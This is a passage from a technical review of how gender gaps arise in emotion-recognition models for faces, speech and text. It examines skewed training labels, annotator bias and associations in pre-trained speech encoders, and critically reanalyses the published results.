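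The results for anger help to separate the two explanations. The set without any women and the set without angry women both contain 6,962 angry men and no angry women, but the second also includes 55,204 women with other expressions. Adding those images widened the gap from 24 to 44 points. If the problem were only a lack of examples of angry women, more images of women should not have made it worse. The result makes sense if the networks learned from the added images that women are not angry.

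Skew in happy or neutral images also changed the gaps on other expressions, by up to 20 points and usually in the opposite direction. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues propose that a network trained on no happy men rarely labels men "happy" and gives them other labels more often, which raises recall for men's other expressions. Happy and neutral are the most common expressions in AffectNet and among the easiest to recognise, so the experiment cannot show which of these properties makes their skew so harmful.

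The accuracy gap grew roughly in proportion to the gender skew in the training data. Women make up 28 percent of the angry images in the original AffectNet. At that share, a straight line between the two extreme results for anger gives a gap of about 20 points, which is probably too high because the gap grew more steeply near the extremes.

The gaps that Hosseini and colleagues measured on four merged datasets, including AffectNet, are broadly consistent with this. They were largest, at about 10 points each, for anger and happiness, which are also the two expressions most skewed by sex in AffectNet. These are gaps in recall, so they do not arise merely from a different mix of expressions in the test images. But the paper does not report which sex scored higher, so readers cannot check whether each gap favours the sex with more training images.

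#### Two expressions skewed in opposite directions

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, extended the experiment to a case much like set B. They made anger more common among one sex and sadness more common among the other, and kept the other five expressions balanced. They compared this with skewing happiness alone and with having unequal numbers of each sex, again using AffectNet and ResNet50.

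On most of the seven measures of model bias, skewing anger and sadness toward opposite genders had the largest effect, followed by skewing happiness and then by including unequal numbers of men and women. Anger and sadness together make up about 15 percent of the balanced images and happiness makes up 46 percent, so the change with the largest effect involved fewer images than the happiness skew. This is partly because several of the measures average over all seven expressions, so a change to two expressions influences the average more than a change to one.

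Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also compared the ranking of datasets by imbalance with the ranking of networks by bias. Across all the gender and race experiments, Cramér's V had a rank correlation of more than 0.53 with every measure of model bias, and 0.70 with the demographic parity gap. Measures of head-count imbalance had correlations of less than 0.15 in absolute value. Among only the datasets with head-count imbalance, one of these correlations rose to 0.83. Head counts therefore have a consistent effect, but it is small enough to be hidden by the effects of label skew.

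The error rate rose by up to 5 percent in the most skewed sets, so skew made the networks less accurate as well as less fair. As in the worked example, this is expected when a classifier learns to rely on sex and the test data do not have the same skew.

All three experiments come from overlapping teams and use FairFace's estimates of gender. Errors in these estimates probably make the effects look smaller, because a training set meant to contain no angry women would still contain a few. The experiments cover only photographs, so they do not show whether label skew matters as much in speech.

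### Label skew and F1 gaps in speech

In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues tested whether emotions with more label skew have larger gaps. For each corpus, they averaged the emotion labels of the women's clips and of the men's clips, then subtracted the men's averages from the women's. For example, if neutral, anger, sadness and happiness make up 20, 30, 40 and 10 percent of women's labels and 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent of men's, the differences are +10, +10, 0 and −20 points. They then correlated these differences with the gaps in F1, using one data point per emotion.

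They repeated this for 15 encoders and the filter-bank baseline. The last column gives the smallest correlation that is significant at the usual 5 percent level for that number of emotions.

| Corpus | Emotions | Lowest to highest correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 4 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CREMA-D | 6 | 0.62 to 0.96 | 0.81 |
| IEMOCAP | 9 | 0.41 to 0.94 | 0.67 |
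| BIIC-NNIME | 11 | 0.35 to 0.73 | 0.60 |
| BIIC-Podcast | 8 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MSP-Podcast | 8 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.71 |

All 96 correlations are positive, so models tended to do better on the sex for which an emotion was more common. Lin and colleagues conclude that the training data strongly influence the gaps in acted corpora and moderately influence them in podcasts.

The evidence is weaker than the high correlations suggest. MSP-IMPROV has only four emotions, so each correlation comes from four points, and only two of the 16 models reach the 0.95 needed for significance. No model reaches that threshold on either podcast corpus. The 16 results for each corpus are not independent, because every model uses the same training and test clips. Even the highest correlation on MSP-Podcast, 0.48, would mean that label skew accounts for only about 23 percent of the variation in the gender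 gap across emotions.

Using F1 is a more serious problem, because F1 rises as an emotion becomes more common in the test clips. If the test clips have the same skew as the training clips, F1 will be higher for the sex with more clips of that emotion, which would produce a positive correlation even if the model had learned nothing from the skew.

The mix of test clips is more likely to contribute to the correlations in some corpora than in others. Where researchers rotate clips between training and testing, Lin and colleagues calculated the skew from the whole corpus, including the test clips. The acted corpora, which have the strongest correlations, are usually tested this way, while the podcast corpora have fixed test sets. The filter-bank baseline was the weakest model but had the highest correlation of all on IEMOCAP, 0.94. A weak model's F1 depends heavily on how common an emotion is,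 so this suggests that the test mix contributes to the correlations. Repeating the analysis with recall and false positive rates would show how much.

### Changing the ratio of men to women in speech data

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues deliberately altered speech data, as the face studies did with photographs. They trained WavLM-based models on versions of MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D with five sex ratios, from 1:1 to 1:40, and left the test sets unchanged.

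The ratio applies to each emotion separately, and the sex with more clips depends on the emotion. In MSP-Podcast, men have more of the angry, disgusted, happy and neutral clips, and women have more of the sad, fearful, surprised and contemptuous ones. Lin and colleagues chose these directions to amplify the skew that the corpus already had. These are the numbers of training clips at 1:20:

| Emotion | Women | Men | Share of women's clips | Share of men's clips |
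|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 688 | 13,771 | 15.8% | 55.8% |
| Happiness | 357 | 7,142 | 8.2% | 29.0% |
| Anger | 167 | 3,357 | 3.8% | 13.6% |
| Disgust | 11 | 235 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 2,051 | 102 | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Surprise | 576 | 28 | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Contempt | 296 | 14 | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Fear | 218 | 10 | 5.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 4,364 | 24,659 | 100% | 100% |

Nearly half of the women's clips are labeled sad, compared with fewer than one in 200 of the men's. The experiment therefore mainly tests label skew, although the 2026 survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* presents it as a test of gender imbalance in general.

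The gaps widened steadily as the ratio grew. The table shows the root mean square of the gaps over all emotions.

| Ratio | Recall gap, MSP-Podcast | False-positive gap, MSP-Podcast | Macro-F1, MSP-Podcast | Recall gap, CREMA-D | False-positive gap, CREMA-D | Macro-F1, CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 1:5 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
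| 1:10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 1:20 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 1:40 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

These results avoid the problem with F1 and test mix, because recall does not depend on how common an emotion is and the test set stays the same. The recall gap more than doubled on MSP-Podcast and tripled on CREMA-D. Macro-F1 hardly changed on MSP-Podcast, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the growing gap.

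The pattern also fits the tie-breaking explanation. A model that uses a male voice as evidence of anger detects more of men's anger but also mislabels more of men's other clips as angry. Both the recall gap and the false-positive gap grew, as would be expected if the model were doing this.

The recall gap also grew roughly with the logarithm of the ratio, as the classifier's cut-off does in the bell-curve example. Each doubling of the ratio added about 2 to 4 points to the gap on MSP-Podcast and about 3 to 7 points on CREMA-D. The match is only rough because the published figures combine several emotions and are given to two decimal places.

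Head-count imbalance could still explain part of the increase. At 1:20, men supply about 5.7 times as many clips as women in the MSP-Podcast training set and about four times as many in the CREMA-D set. The models also had very few examples of some groups, with only ten clips of frightened men in MSP-Podcast and two of sad men in CREMA-D. The face experiments suggest that label skew matters more than either factor, but *EMO-Debias* has no condition that changes head counts alone.

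#### The gap that remains at 1:1

At a 1:1 ratio, women and men have the same number of clips of every emotion, so neither kind of imbalance should exist. The recall gap was still 8 points on MSP-Podcast and 10 points on CREMA-D.

Some of this is random variation, which inflates a root mean square just as it inflates an average of absolute gaps. The first CREMA-D test set has only seven clips of sad men, 15 of happy men and 18 of disgusted men. If a model's true recall were 70 percent for both sexes on every emotion, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points on these clips, more than the 10 points measured. This estimate uses only each clip's main emotion and treats the clips as independent, and averaging over the other test sets would change it. Still, the CREMA-D result gives no clear evidence of a gap at 1:1.

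Chance explains less of the gap on MSP-Podcast, where the test set is much larger. The same calculation with a recall of 60 percent gives about 4 points, half of the measured gap. Most of that estimate comes from rare emotions, and it would be higher if the calculation accounted for the fact that clips from the same speaker tend to be similar. Subtracting the square of the estimate from the square of the measured gap, then taking the square root, leaves about 7 points that need another explanation.

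Groups with equal numbers of clips can still differ. Lin and colleagues balanced the clips by main emotion, but the models train on the full distribution of listeners' votes. If women's angry clips drew more votes for sadness than men's did, the labels would still differ between the sexes. The number of speakers can also differ, since one person may supply hundreds of clips and another only a few. Even with matched numbers and votes, a gap would remain if one sex expressed some emotions more clearly than the other.

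## Annotators who label men and women differently

Annotation bias occurs when annotators label the same expression differently depending on the sex of the person they see or hear. Balancing a dataset equalises its labels, but the labels match the expressions only if annotators judge women and men by the same standard.

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, define it exactly for faces. They describe each face by its action units, the coded movements of facial muscles. If Y is the emotion label, Z the person's sex and AU the action units, the annotations are unbiased when Y is independent of Z given AU. For happiness, this means

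P(label "happy" | AU6, AU12, woman) = P(label "happy" | AU6, AU12, man).

AU6 is the cheek raiser, which also narrows the eyes, and AU12 is the lip-corner puller. Together they are the standard coding of a happy face. The equation has the same form as equalized odds but applies to the annotators' labels instead of a model's predictions.

Label skew is any difference in how often men and women are given a label, whatever its cause. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that men are overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy faces in a huge collection of web images, much as in AffectNet. Women may smile in more of the photographs, annotators or classifiers may be quicker to call a woman happy, or both may be true. Chen and Joo point out that these two effects can also cancel out. If women in a dataset smile less than men but annotators label their smiles "happy" more readily, the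 two sexes may have equal shares of happy labels even though the annotators are biased.

### Labels on faces with the same muscle movements

Chen and Joo measured the action units with OpenFace, a program that estimates how strongly each one appears in an image. They first checked whether it works equally well on both sexes, using 24,600 photographs from EmotioNet, a dataset in which trained coders marked the action units by hand. OpenFace was right about the cheek raiser in 86.0 percent of women's photographs and 85.9 percent of men's, and about the lip-corner puller in 88.5 percent of women's and 88.7 percent of men's. Neither difference is significant.

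Chen and Joo then ran OpenFace on two laboratory datasets, KDEF and the Chicago Face Database (CFD), in which people pose expressions for the camera, and on three web datasets, ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet. Annotators labelled half of AffectNet by hand, and a network trained on those labels labelled the other half. For each combination of the two action units, Chen and Joo compared the percentages of women and men labelled "happy". The table gives these percentages, women first, with a dash for combinations with too few photographs.

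| Dataset | Neither unit | Cheek raiser only | Lip-corner puller only | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | – | – | – | 77.1 / 83.8 |
| CFD | – | – | 48.7 / 38.3 | 89.0 / 88.4 |
| ExpW | 21.5 / 17.6 | 28.5 / 24.6 | 77.0 / 66.3 | 87.0 / 80.1 |
| RAF-DB | 19.2 / 19.7 | 25.4 / 23.2 | 86.8 / 82.2 | 90.5 / 80.8 |
| AffectNet, by hand | 12.5 / 8.6 | 25.4 / 25.1 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 86.0 / 77.8 |
| AffectNet, by network | 23.6 / 15.1 | 51.8 / 43.1 | 87.3 / 81.1 | 93.4 / 90.7 |

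Chen and Joo found that in all the web datasets, women with raised lip corners were 3 to 12 percentage points more likely to be labeled "happy" than men with the same action units. They found no significant difference in the laboratory datasets, which they attribute to vetting by experts.

The laboratory datasets are small, with about 1,000 photographs each. On CFD faces with only the lip corners raised, the gap was 10 points, almost the same as in ExpW, but there were too few such faces for the gap to be significant (p = 0.23). The laboratory data therefore cannot rule out a bias as large as the one in the web data.

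#### Anger

Anger combines four action units: a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. Many of these had too few faces to compare, so Chen and Joo compared faces on one unit at a time. The table shows the percentage of faces labelled "angry", with women first.

| Dataset | Brow not lowered | Brow lowered |
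|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 6.0 / 9.0 | 46.5 / 40.5 |
| CFD | 9.1 / 7.5 | 93.3 / 100 |
| ExpW | 3.3 / 4.1 | 12.6 / 14.5 |
| RAF-DB | 3.0 / 8.9 | 6.1 / 29.5 |
| AffectNet, by hand | 3.6 / 8.3 | 11.2 / 28.7 |
| AffectNet, by network | 1.9 / 9.5 | 11.8 / 37.4 |

RAF-DB annotators labelled men with a lowered brow "angry" almost five times as often as women with a lowered brow. In ExpW, the difference was 2 points and not significant.

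The evidence for anger is weaker than for happiness. A man and a woman who both lower their brows may still differ in the other three units. Chen and Joo could not check OpenFace on tightened eyelids or tightened lips because EmotioNet has no codes for them. OpenFace was also less accurate on men's lowered brows (85.4 percent) than on women's (92.8 percent). Chen and Joo chose a separate threshold for each sex, which brought both accuracies to about 86 percent, mainly by lowering accuracy on women. If the new threshold for women was lower, more women without lowered brows were counted as lowering them, which would reduce the share of women in that group labeled angry.

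Chen and Joo found no comparable differences for other expressions, partly because those expressions are rare. Fear and disgust each make up about 1 percent of the hand-labelled AffectNet images.

### What trained networks inherited

Chen and Joo conclude from the happiness figures that the network behind AffectNet's automatic labels learned the annotators' bias. For anger, the network seems to have increased the bias. Among faces without a lowered brow, men were labelled "angry" 2.3 times as often as women in the hand-labelled half and 5 times as often in the automatically labelled half. The two halves contain different photographs, so the images may explain part of the increase.

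They also trained a ResNet-50 on ExpW to detect happiness and tested it on CFD faces, balanced so that the same share of women and men were happy. The published percentages match a test set of 383 women and 383 men, with 139 happy faces in each group. The network labelled 150 women and 128 men "happy".

Chen and Joo then changed some of the ExpW labels at random until women and men with the same action units had the same share of "happy" labels. A network trained on these labels classified 140 women and 138 men as happy.

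Because changing labels may amount to training on falsified data, they also proposed a method that leaves them alone. It adds a penalty to the training objective for each group of three faces, of which a and b have the same action units and c has different ones:

max(0, d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α).

Here d is the squared distance between the network's internal representations of two faces, and α is a fixed margin. The penalty trains the network to represent faces with the same muscle movements similarly, whatever their sex or label. Over five runs, it cut the gap between the shares of women and men that ResNet-50 labelled "happy" from 5.9 to 0.6 points. With the smaller MobileNetV2, that gap fell from 7.9 to 2.8 points. With ResNet-50 trained on AffectNet's automatic labels, the gap for anger fell from 6.4 to 1.8 points. The results varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, and Chen and Joo do not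 report how the method affected accuracy.

### Errors in the detector and gaps in the coding

OpenFace makes mistakes on more than one photograph in ten. Chen and Joo argue that its errors are equally common for both sexes, so any difference that remains between men and women with the same action units must come from the labels.

This does not follow if women in a dataset actually smile more than men. Suppose 56 percent of women and 39 percent of men smile, matching the shares labeled "happy" in AffectNet, and annotators label every smile correctly. Suppose also that a detector finds 85 percent of smiles and wrongly reports one on 10 percent of other faces, for both sexes. It would be about 88 percent accurate, close to OpenFace's accuracy on the lip-corner puller.

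Among faces on which the detector reports a smile, 92 percent of the women and 84 percent of the men are smiling. Among the other faces, 17 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men are smiling, because women smile more often and the detector therefore misses more of their smiles. These gaps of roughly 8 and 7 points are about as large as those in the web data, even though the annotators here have no bias.

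Detector errors can distort the comparison even more when an expression is rare. If 13 percent of men and 5 percent of women lower their brows in anger, and a detector correctly flags 70 percent of those faces and wrongly flags 12 percent of the others, then 47 percent of the men it flags would be angry, compared with 23 percent of the women it flags.

Neither the laboratory results nor the relabelling experiment settles whether annotators label men and women differently. Everyone in KDEF poses the same seven expressions, so women and men smile equally often and equal detector errors produce no gap. A network trained on raw ExpW could have learned a real difference in how often women and men smile, and relabelling removes the link between sex and happiness whether it came from that difference or from the annotators. The second network was also trained on a subset with equal numbers of women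 and men for each combination of action units, so its training data differed in more than the labels.

Another objection is that two action units may not capture everything about a smile. A yes-or-no code treats faint and broad smiles alike, so Chen and Joo also fitted regressions on the intensity of each unit. Sex remained a significant predictor of the "happy" label in all the web data. These regressions leave out other cues, such as parted lips or head tilt. Chen and Joo argue that random departures from the coding rule should be similar in women and men. But *Model Gender Interacts With Expressed Emotion to Enhance Startle* cites findings that women smile more and show positive emotions more clearly, so the departures may not be random.

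The check on OpenFace also relies on EmotioNet's coders being unbiased. Chen and Joo think they probably were, because a coder judges one small part of the face at a time, whereas someone choosing an emotion looks at the whole face and notices the person's sex.

### Identical movements on women's and men's faces

An experiment can avoid using the detector by putting the same movement on different faces. In *Characteristics of healthy Japanese young adults*, Hama and Koeda (2023) animated two female and two male Japanese faces with identical muscle movements. The resulting 1,224 short videos showed 17 versions of each of six emotions at three strengths. They asked 30 students to name the emotion and rate its intensity.

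The students recognised happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise better on the female faces and anger better on the male faces. They also judged the same happy and surprised movements as more intense on female faces, but intensity did not differ significantly for anger. The results for happiness and anger are in the same direction as Chen and Joo's, although four faces are too few to separate the effect of sex from the effects of individual faces.

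Annotators may label men and women differently because of stereotypes. According to *Not Only Top-Down*, people generally associate sadness, happiness and fear with women, and anger, contempt and disgust with men. Face shape may also matter. *The adaptive value associated with expressing and perceiving angry-male and happy-female faces* reviews studies in which the gender difference disappeared once researchers matched male and female faces on cues such as thick eyebrows and a high forehead. In *When he smiles*, participants judged feminised versions of faces happier than masculinised versions. Under Chen and Joo's definition, a label that depends on eyebrow thickness is biased if men have thicker eyebrows, even if the annotator holds no stereotype.

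Observers are sometimes more likely to label a man's expression "happy" than a woman's. *The Expressive Triad* cites earlier work in which observers saw a slight smile as neutral on a woman but happy on a man, perhaps because they expect women to smile.

A panel with equal numbers of female and male annotators would probably not solve the problem. Hama and Koeda found that women were better at recognising emotions overall, but the recognition gap between female and male faces was about the same for female and male students, except on happy faces. Female and male participants in *When he smiles* also judged the faces similarly.

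### Raters' sex in speech corpora

Speech has no equivalent of action units, so researchers cannot easily find two clips with the same expression and compare their labels. They have instead examined whether women and men hear emotions differently.

Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, studied the two men and four women who labelled IEMOCAP. At least three of them rated each clip, and the emotion chosen most often became its label. For 7,362 clips covering five emotions, Chien and Lee compared the men's consensus and the women's consensus with that label. The two groups differed on 4,324 clips, or 59 percent.

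| Label | Clips | Men's consensus matches | Women's consensus matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,706 | 90.0% | 34.8% |
| Happiness | 1,633 | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Anger | 1,099 | 90.8% | 50.8% |
| Sadness | 1,080 | 85.8% | 53.8% |
| Frustration | 1,844 | 29.2% | 75.7% |
| All | 7,362 | 80.7% | 59.9% |

The men's figure for frustration is probably a mistake. It would have to be about 53 percent to fit the overall figure of 80.7 percent and the figures for clips on which the two groups disagreed. Even with that correction, frustration is the only emotion for which the women's consensus matched the label more often than the men's did.

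These percentages partly reflect who voted on each clip. If two men and one woman rate a clip and the men agree, their choice automatically becomes the label. The table also includes only two male raters, and two other men might have given different results.

Chien and Lee built a two-stage model in response. The first stage removes information about the rater's sex from the model's representation, using adversarial training and a penalty on the distance between the male and female raters' groups. The second predicts how male or female raters would label a clip, and a user can switch between these predictions and a gender-neutral one.

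On the clips where the raters' groups disagreed, the first stage brought the model's predictions closer to parity between the groups for all five emotions. The parity score, which is 0 at best, fell from 0.43 to 0.13 for happiness and from 0.63 to 0.45 for frustration. On the clips where the groups agreed, F1 fell by 1 to 2 points for four emotions and from 88.5 to 80.0 for sadness, which Chien and Lee leave out when they describe the loss as slight.

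Annotation bias in Chen and Joo's sense means that raters apply different standards to women and men, which is separate from disagreement between female and male raters. Female raters could label more clips "frustrated" than male raters do and still apply the same standard to female and male speakers. To test for this bias, researchers would also have to compare the votes by speaker's sex and have some independent measure of what the speaker expressed.

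Acted recordings give a rough measure of whether listeners judge men and women differently, because the actor's intended emotion is known. In *Gender Differences in the Recognition of Vocal Emotions*, Lausen and Schacht (2018) split 290 listeners into two groups. Those who heard single words and invented words identified emotions better in men's voices, while those who heard sentences and wordless sounds such as laughter or crying did better with women's voices. The pattern also varied by emotion, and they found no systematic influence of the speaker's sex.

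In *Perception of emotionally loaded vocal expressions*, a study in five countries, the speaker's sex strongly affected whether listeners recognised the emotion, while the listener's sex had no significant effect. Listeners in Estonia and Russia mostly failed to recognise the emotion in clips spoken by men. Neither study can show whether the listeners or the actors caused the difference, but they give no reason to assume that the pattern found in faces applies to voices.

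### Ratings of emotional intensity in videos

The same problem arises with intensity ratings when both voice and face are present. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Hauke Licht compared language models' scores for RAVDESS videos with the average of ten human ratings, and most of the models underestimated intensity more for men than for women.

With emotion, sentence and instructed strength held constant, human raters scored actresses as more intense than actors by 5.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 percent interval 1.1 to 9.9). The interval is wide because the 624 test clips come from only 12 people. The published averages are consistent with a split of seven women and five men.

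The models widened this difference. The table shows each model's average error relative to the human raters, in points on the same scale. A positive gap means the model scored women higher relative to men than the raters did. The last column gives the gap for a second dataset of speeches in the Canadian House of Commons.

| Model | Error, women | Error, men | Gap, actors | Gap, parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
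| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | −6.2 | −6.4 | +0.2 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −6.3 | −7.4 | +1.1 | +3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | −5.8 | −10.7 | +4.9 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −7.3 | −13.8 | +6.6 | +3.1 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | −7.7 | −15.7 | +8.0 | +2.4 |

Licht reports that the gap for actors is significant for every model except Qwen 3 Omni Thinking. The significance test treats 120 resamples of the same videos as independent measurements, which makes small differences look certain. In regressions that account for repeated clips of the same actor, the gap is significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni Instruct.

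All these gaps are measured against human ratings, which may be biased. Qwen 3 Omni Thinking's errors are almost equal for actors and actresses, which makes it appear fair but also means it reproduces nearly all of the raters' 5.5-point difference between them. Licht writes that the true intensity is unknown, so the comparison cannot show whether the actresses performed more intensely or the model shares a bias with the raters.

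Licht could not test the human raters for bias on the parliamentary speeches, because the speakers differ in both what they say and how they say it. The models' scores also correlated poorly with the human ratings on these speeches, at 0.46 or less, and Qwen 2.5 Omni raised men's scores relative to women's.

### How biased labels distort a measured gap

When the labels are biased, equal accuracy for men and women does not show that a model treats them equally. Suppose a test set has 100 angry women, 100 angry men and 100 calm people of each sex. Annotators label only 70 of the angry women "angry", but they label all the angry men and 20 of the calm men "angry". The table shows three models' recall for anger, measured first against the real expressions and then against the labels. Gaps are in percentage points, women minus men.

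| Model | Real recall, women / men | Real gap | Measured recall, women / men | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 70% / 100% | −30 | 100% / 100% | 0 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% / 100% | 0 | 100% / 83% | +17 |
| Finds 80 angry women, including the 70 labelled, and 90 angry men | 80% / 90% | −10 | 100% / 75% | +25 |

The first model has no measured gap, yet it misses 30 angry women and wrongly labels 20 calm men "angry". The second has no real gap but appears worse at recognising men's anger. The third does better on men but appears to do better on women. A measured gap can therefore be too small, too large or reversed.

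*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) shows how large the effect could be, using evidence from text. It uses 1,001 sentences in which people described an event linked to a given emotion. Five annotators guessed the emotion from seven options after the emotion word was removed. The majority guess was wrong for 23.4 percent of men's sentences and 18.2 percent of women's.

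When models are scored against the annotators' majority label, a model that always recovered the author's emotion would be marked wrong wherever the majority chose a different one. It would therefore seem 5 points less accurate on men, while a model that copied the majority would show no gap. The annotators may not be to blame, since men's sentences may contain fewer clues, but the effect on the measured gap is the same.

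The same problem affects many of the gaps in facial expression models. Hosseini and colleagues merged four datasets, three of which are the web datasets where Chen and Joo found that men and women with the same action units were labelled differently. The recall gaps were largest for happiness and anger, the two expressions for which those labels differed most. The test labels may therefore account for some of each gap, but they could equally be making it look smaller than it is.

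## Whether the model's design or pre-training causes the gap

A gap could also start in the model. When Lin and colleagues balanced the MSP-Podcast training clips in *EMO-Debias*, a recall gap of 8 points remained. Such a remainder might come from the network's architecture, or from patterns that an encoder picks up before it sees any emotion label. This explanation combines three claims:

- Architecture: with the same training data, some network designs produce larger gaps than others.
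- Pre-training: an encoder trained on unlabelled speech represents one sex's voices as more similar to certain emotions.
- Transmission: an emotion classifier built on that encoder inherits the association and therefore treats women and men differently.

An encoder could contain a strong association that the classifier on top of it doesn't use, so evidence for the second claim is not evidence for the third.

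### Measuring an association inside an encoder

Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) introduced the Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT) in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*. It measures whether female or male voices lie closer to pleasant speech in an encoder's representation. They compared recordings of 60 women and 60 men of similar ages reading the same paragraph.

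The pleasant and unpleasant clips came from the Morgan Emotional Speech Set (MESS), in which six young actors read neutral sentences in happy, sad, angry and calm voices. Ten listeners had rated how positive each clip sounded. Slaughter and colleagues took each actor's ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated clips, so the 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant clips had the same voices.

The test has three steps:

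1. Run each clip through the encoder, average the vectors over time within each layer, and add up the layer averages. Each clip is now a single vector.
2. For each reader's vector w, compute s(w) = (mean cosine similarity to the pleasant clips) − (mean cosine similarity to the unpleasant clips). Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
3. Compute the effect size d = (mean s for women − mean s for men) / (standard deviation of s over all 120 readers).

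If s averages 0.02 for women and 0.01 for men, and its standard deviation is 0.01, then d = 1. A positive d means female voices lie closer to pleasant speech. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

With equal numbers of women and men, d cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation in the denominator also grows as the difference between the sexes' average scores grows. The highest d in the studies below, 1.77, means that the two sexes hardly overlap on s. If each sex's scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would correctly sort about 97 percent of the readers by sex.

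A large d can still come from a tiny difference. In the example above, the sexes differ by only 0.01 in cosine similarity. If pleasant and unpleasant clips differ by much more than that, a classifier could separate them with hardly any influence from the speaker's sex. The test does not include this comparison.

### The case that the association reaches the classifier

Slaughter and colleagues tested 16 encoders from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper families, and 14 of them placed female voices closer than male voices to pleasant speech. People show the same tendency in a psychological test of implicit associations. The researchers also tested five other contrasts, such as young against old speakers and American against foreign accents. Across all six contrasts, 79 of the 96 effect sizes favoured the group that people tend to favour.

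Slaughter and colleagues then used all 1,800 MESS clips to train classifiers on top of each encoder to predict valence, and applied them to the recordings from the association tests. In 66 of 96 cases (69 percent), the group closer to pleasant speech in the encoder also received higher valence predictions. Average predicted valence across the 16 encoders was higher for women than for men. The researchers concluded that bias in a pre-trained model can carry through to emotion recognition.

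The 69 percent agreement could be a coincidence, which weakens it as evidence. In 82 percent of tests, the encoder's effect size points towards the group that people favour. If the classifiers favoured that group in 80 percent of tests, regardless of the encoder's effect size, the two would agree 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 69 percent of the time. The voices could produce this pattern, for example if higher-pitched speech resembles the actors' happy clips. The classifiers also trained on the same clips that define "pleasant" in the association test, which makes agreement more likely.

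The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because the speakers read a set paragraph and their recordings had no emotion labels to compare with the predictions. A classifier that rates women's voices as more pleasant would probably detect women's happiness more often and miss their sadness more often, but the experiment did not test that.

### How design and pre-training change the association

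Pre-trained encoders differ in architecture, size and training data all at once. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) removed some of these differences by comparing encoders all trained on the same 960 hours of audiobook recordings. For each of three training methods, it compared a narrow, deep network (12 layers) with a wide, shallow one (3 layers) that had nearly the same number of parameters. One method, MelHuBERT, is a variant of HuBERT that needs less computation and starts from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. The table gives d for gender.

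| Training method | Narrow and deep | Wide and shallow | Standard size |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| HuBERT | 0.91 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| MelHuBERT | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The shallow network had the weaker association in all three pairs. The association did not rise or fall consistently with model size. The standard wav2vec 2.0, with over four times as many parameters as the small ones, has a d of 1.21, but the large version has a d of only 0.58. The paper gives one value per design, so it does not show how much d would vary if the same design were trained twice. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that the choice of 60 readers per group gives d a standard error of about 0.12, far too small to explain the difference between 0.07 and 0.85.

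Some of the association exists before any learning. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a hand-designed summary of the sound's spectrum, have an effect size (d) of 0.50, while three other hand-designed representations range from −0.04 to 0.17. Randomly initialised MelHuBERT networks also had large effect sizes. But the association generally grew with longer pre-training, and most of the trained encoders had larger effect sizes than any of the hand-designed features.

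These results support the claims about architecture and pre-training only for representations, because the study did not train an emotion classifier. Its main lesson for emotion recognition is that an encoder's association score depends on its design even when the audio is the same, so a high score alone does not show that the pre-training recordings contained stereotypes.

The mix of women and men in those recordings may matter less than expected. *Don't speak too fast* (2021) varied this mix and found that encoders do not necessarily need gender-balanced audio to work well on later tasks. But this result concerns overall performance, and a model can perform well overall and still have a wide gender gap.

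### The contrary result in *Emo-bias*

In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues applied the same test to their 15 encoders. All had positive effect sizes (d), from 0.29 for a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on varied audio to 1.77 for VQ-APC. If classifiers inherit this association, those built on encoders with a larger d should do relatively better on women's positive emotions and men's negative ones. They therefore correlated d with the valence gap, which is the sum of the F1 gaps on positive emotions minus the sum on negative ones.

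They did this for each of the six corpora and repeated it with four sources of pleasant and unpleasant clips. Each row of the table uses a different source.

| Source of valence clips | BIIC-Podcast | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MSP-IMPROV | BIIC-NNIME | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESS | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| BIIC-NNIME | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
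| MSP-IMPROV | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.31 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| MSP-Podcast | −0.30 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.32 |

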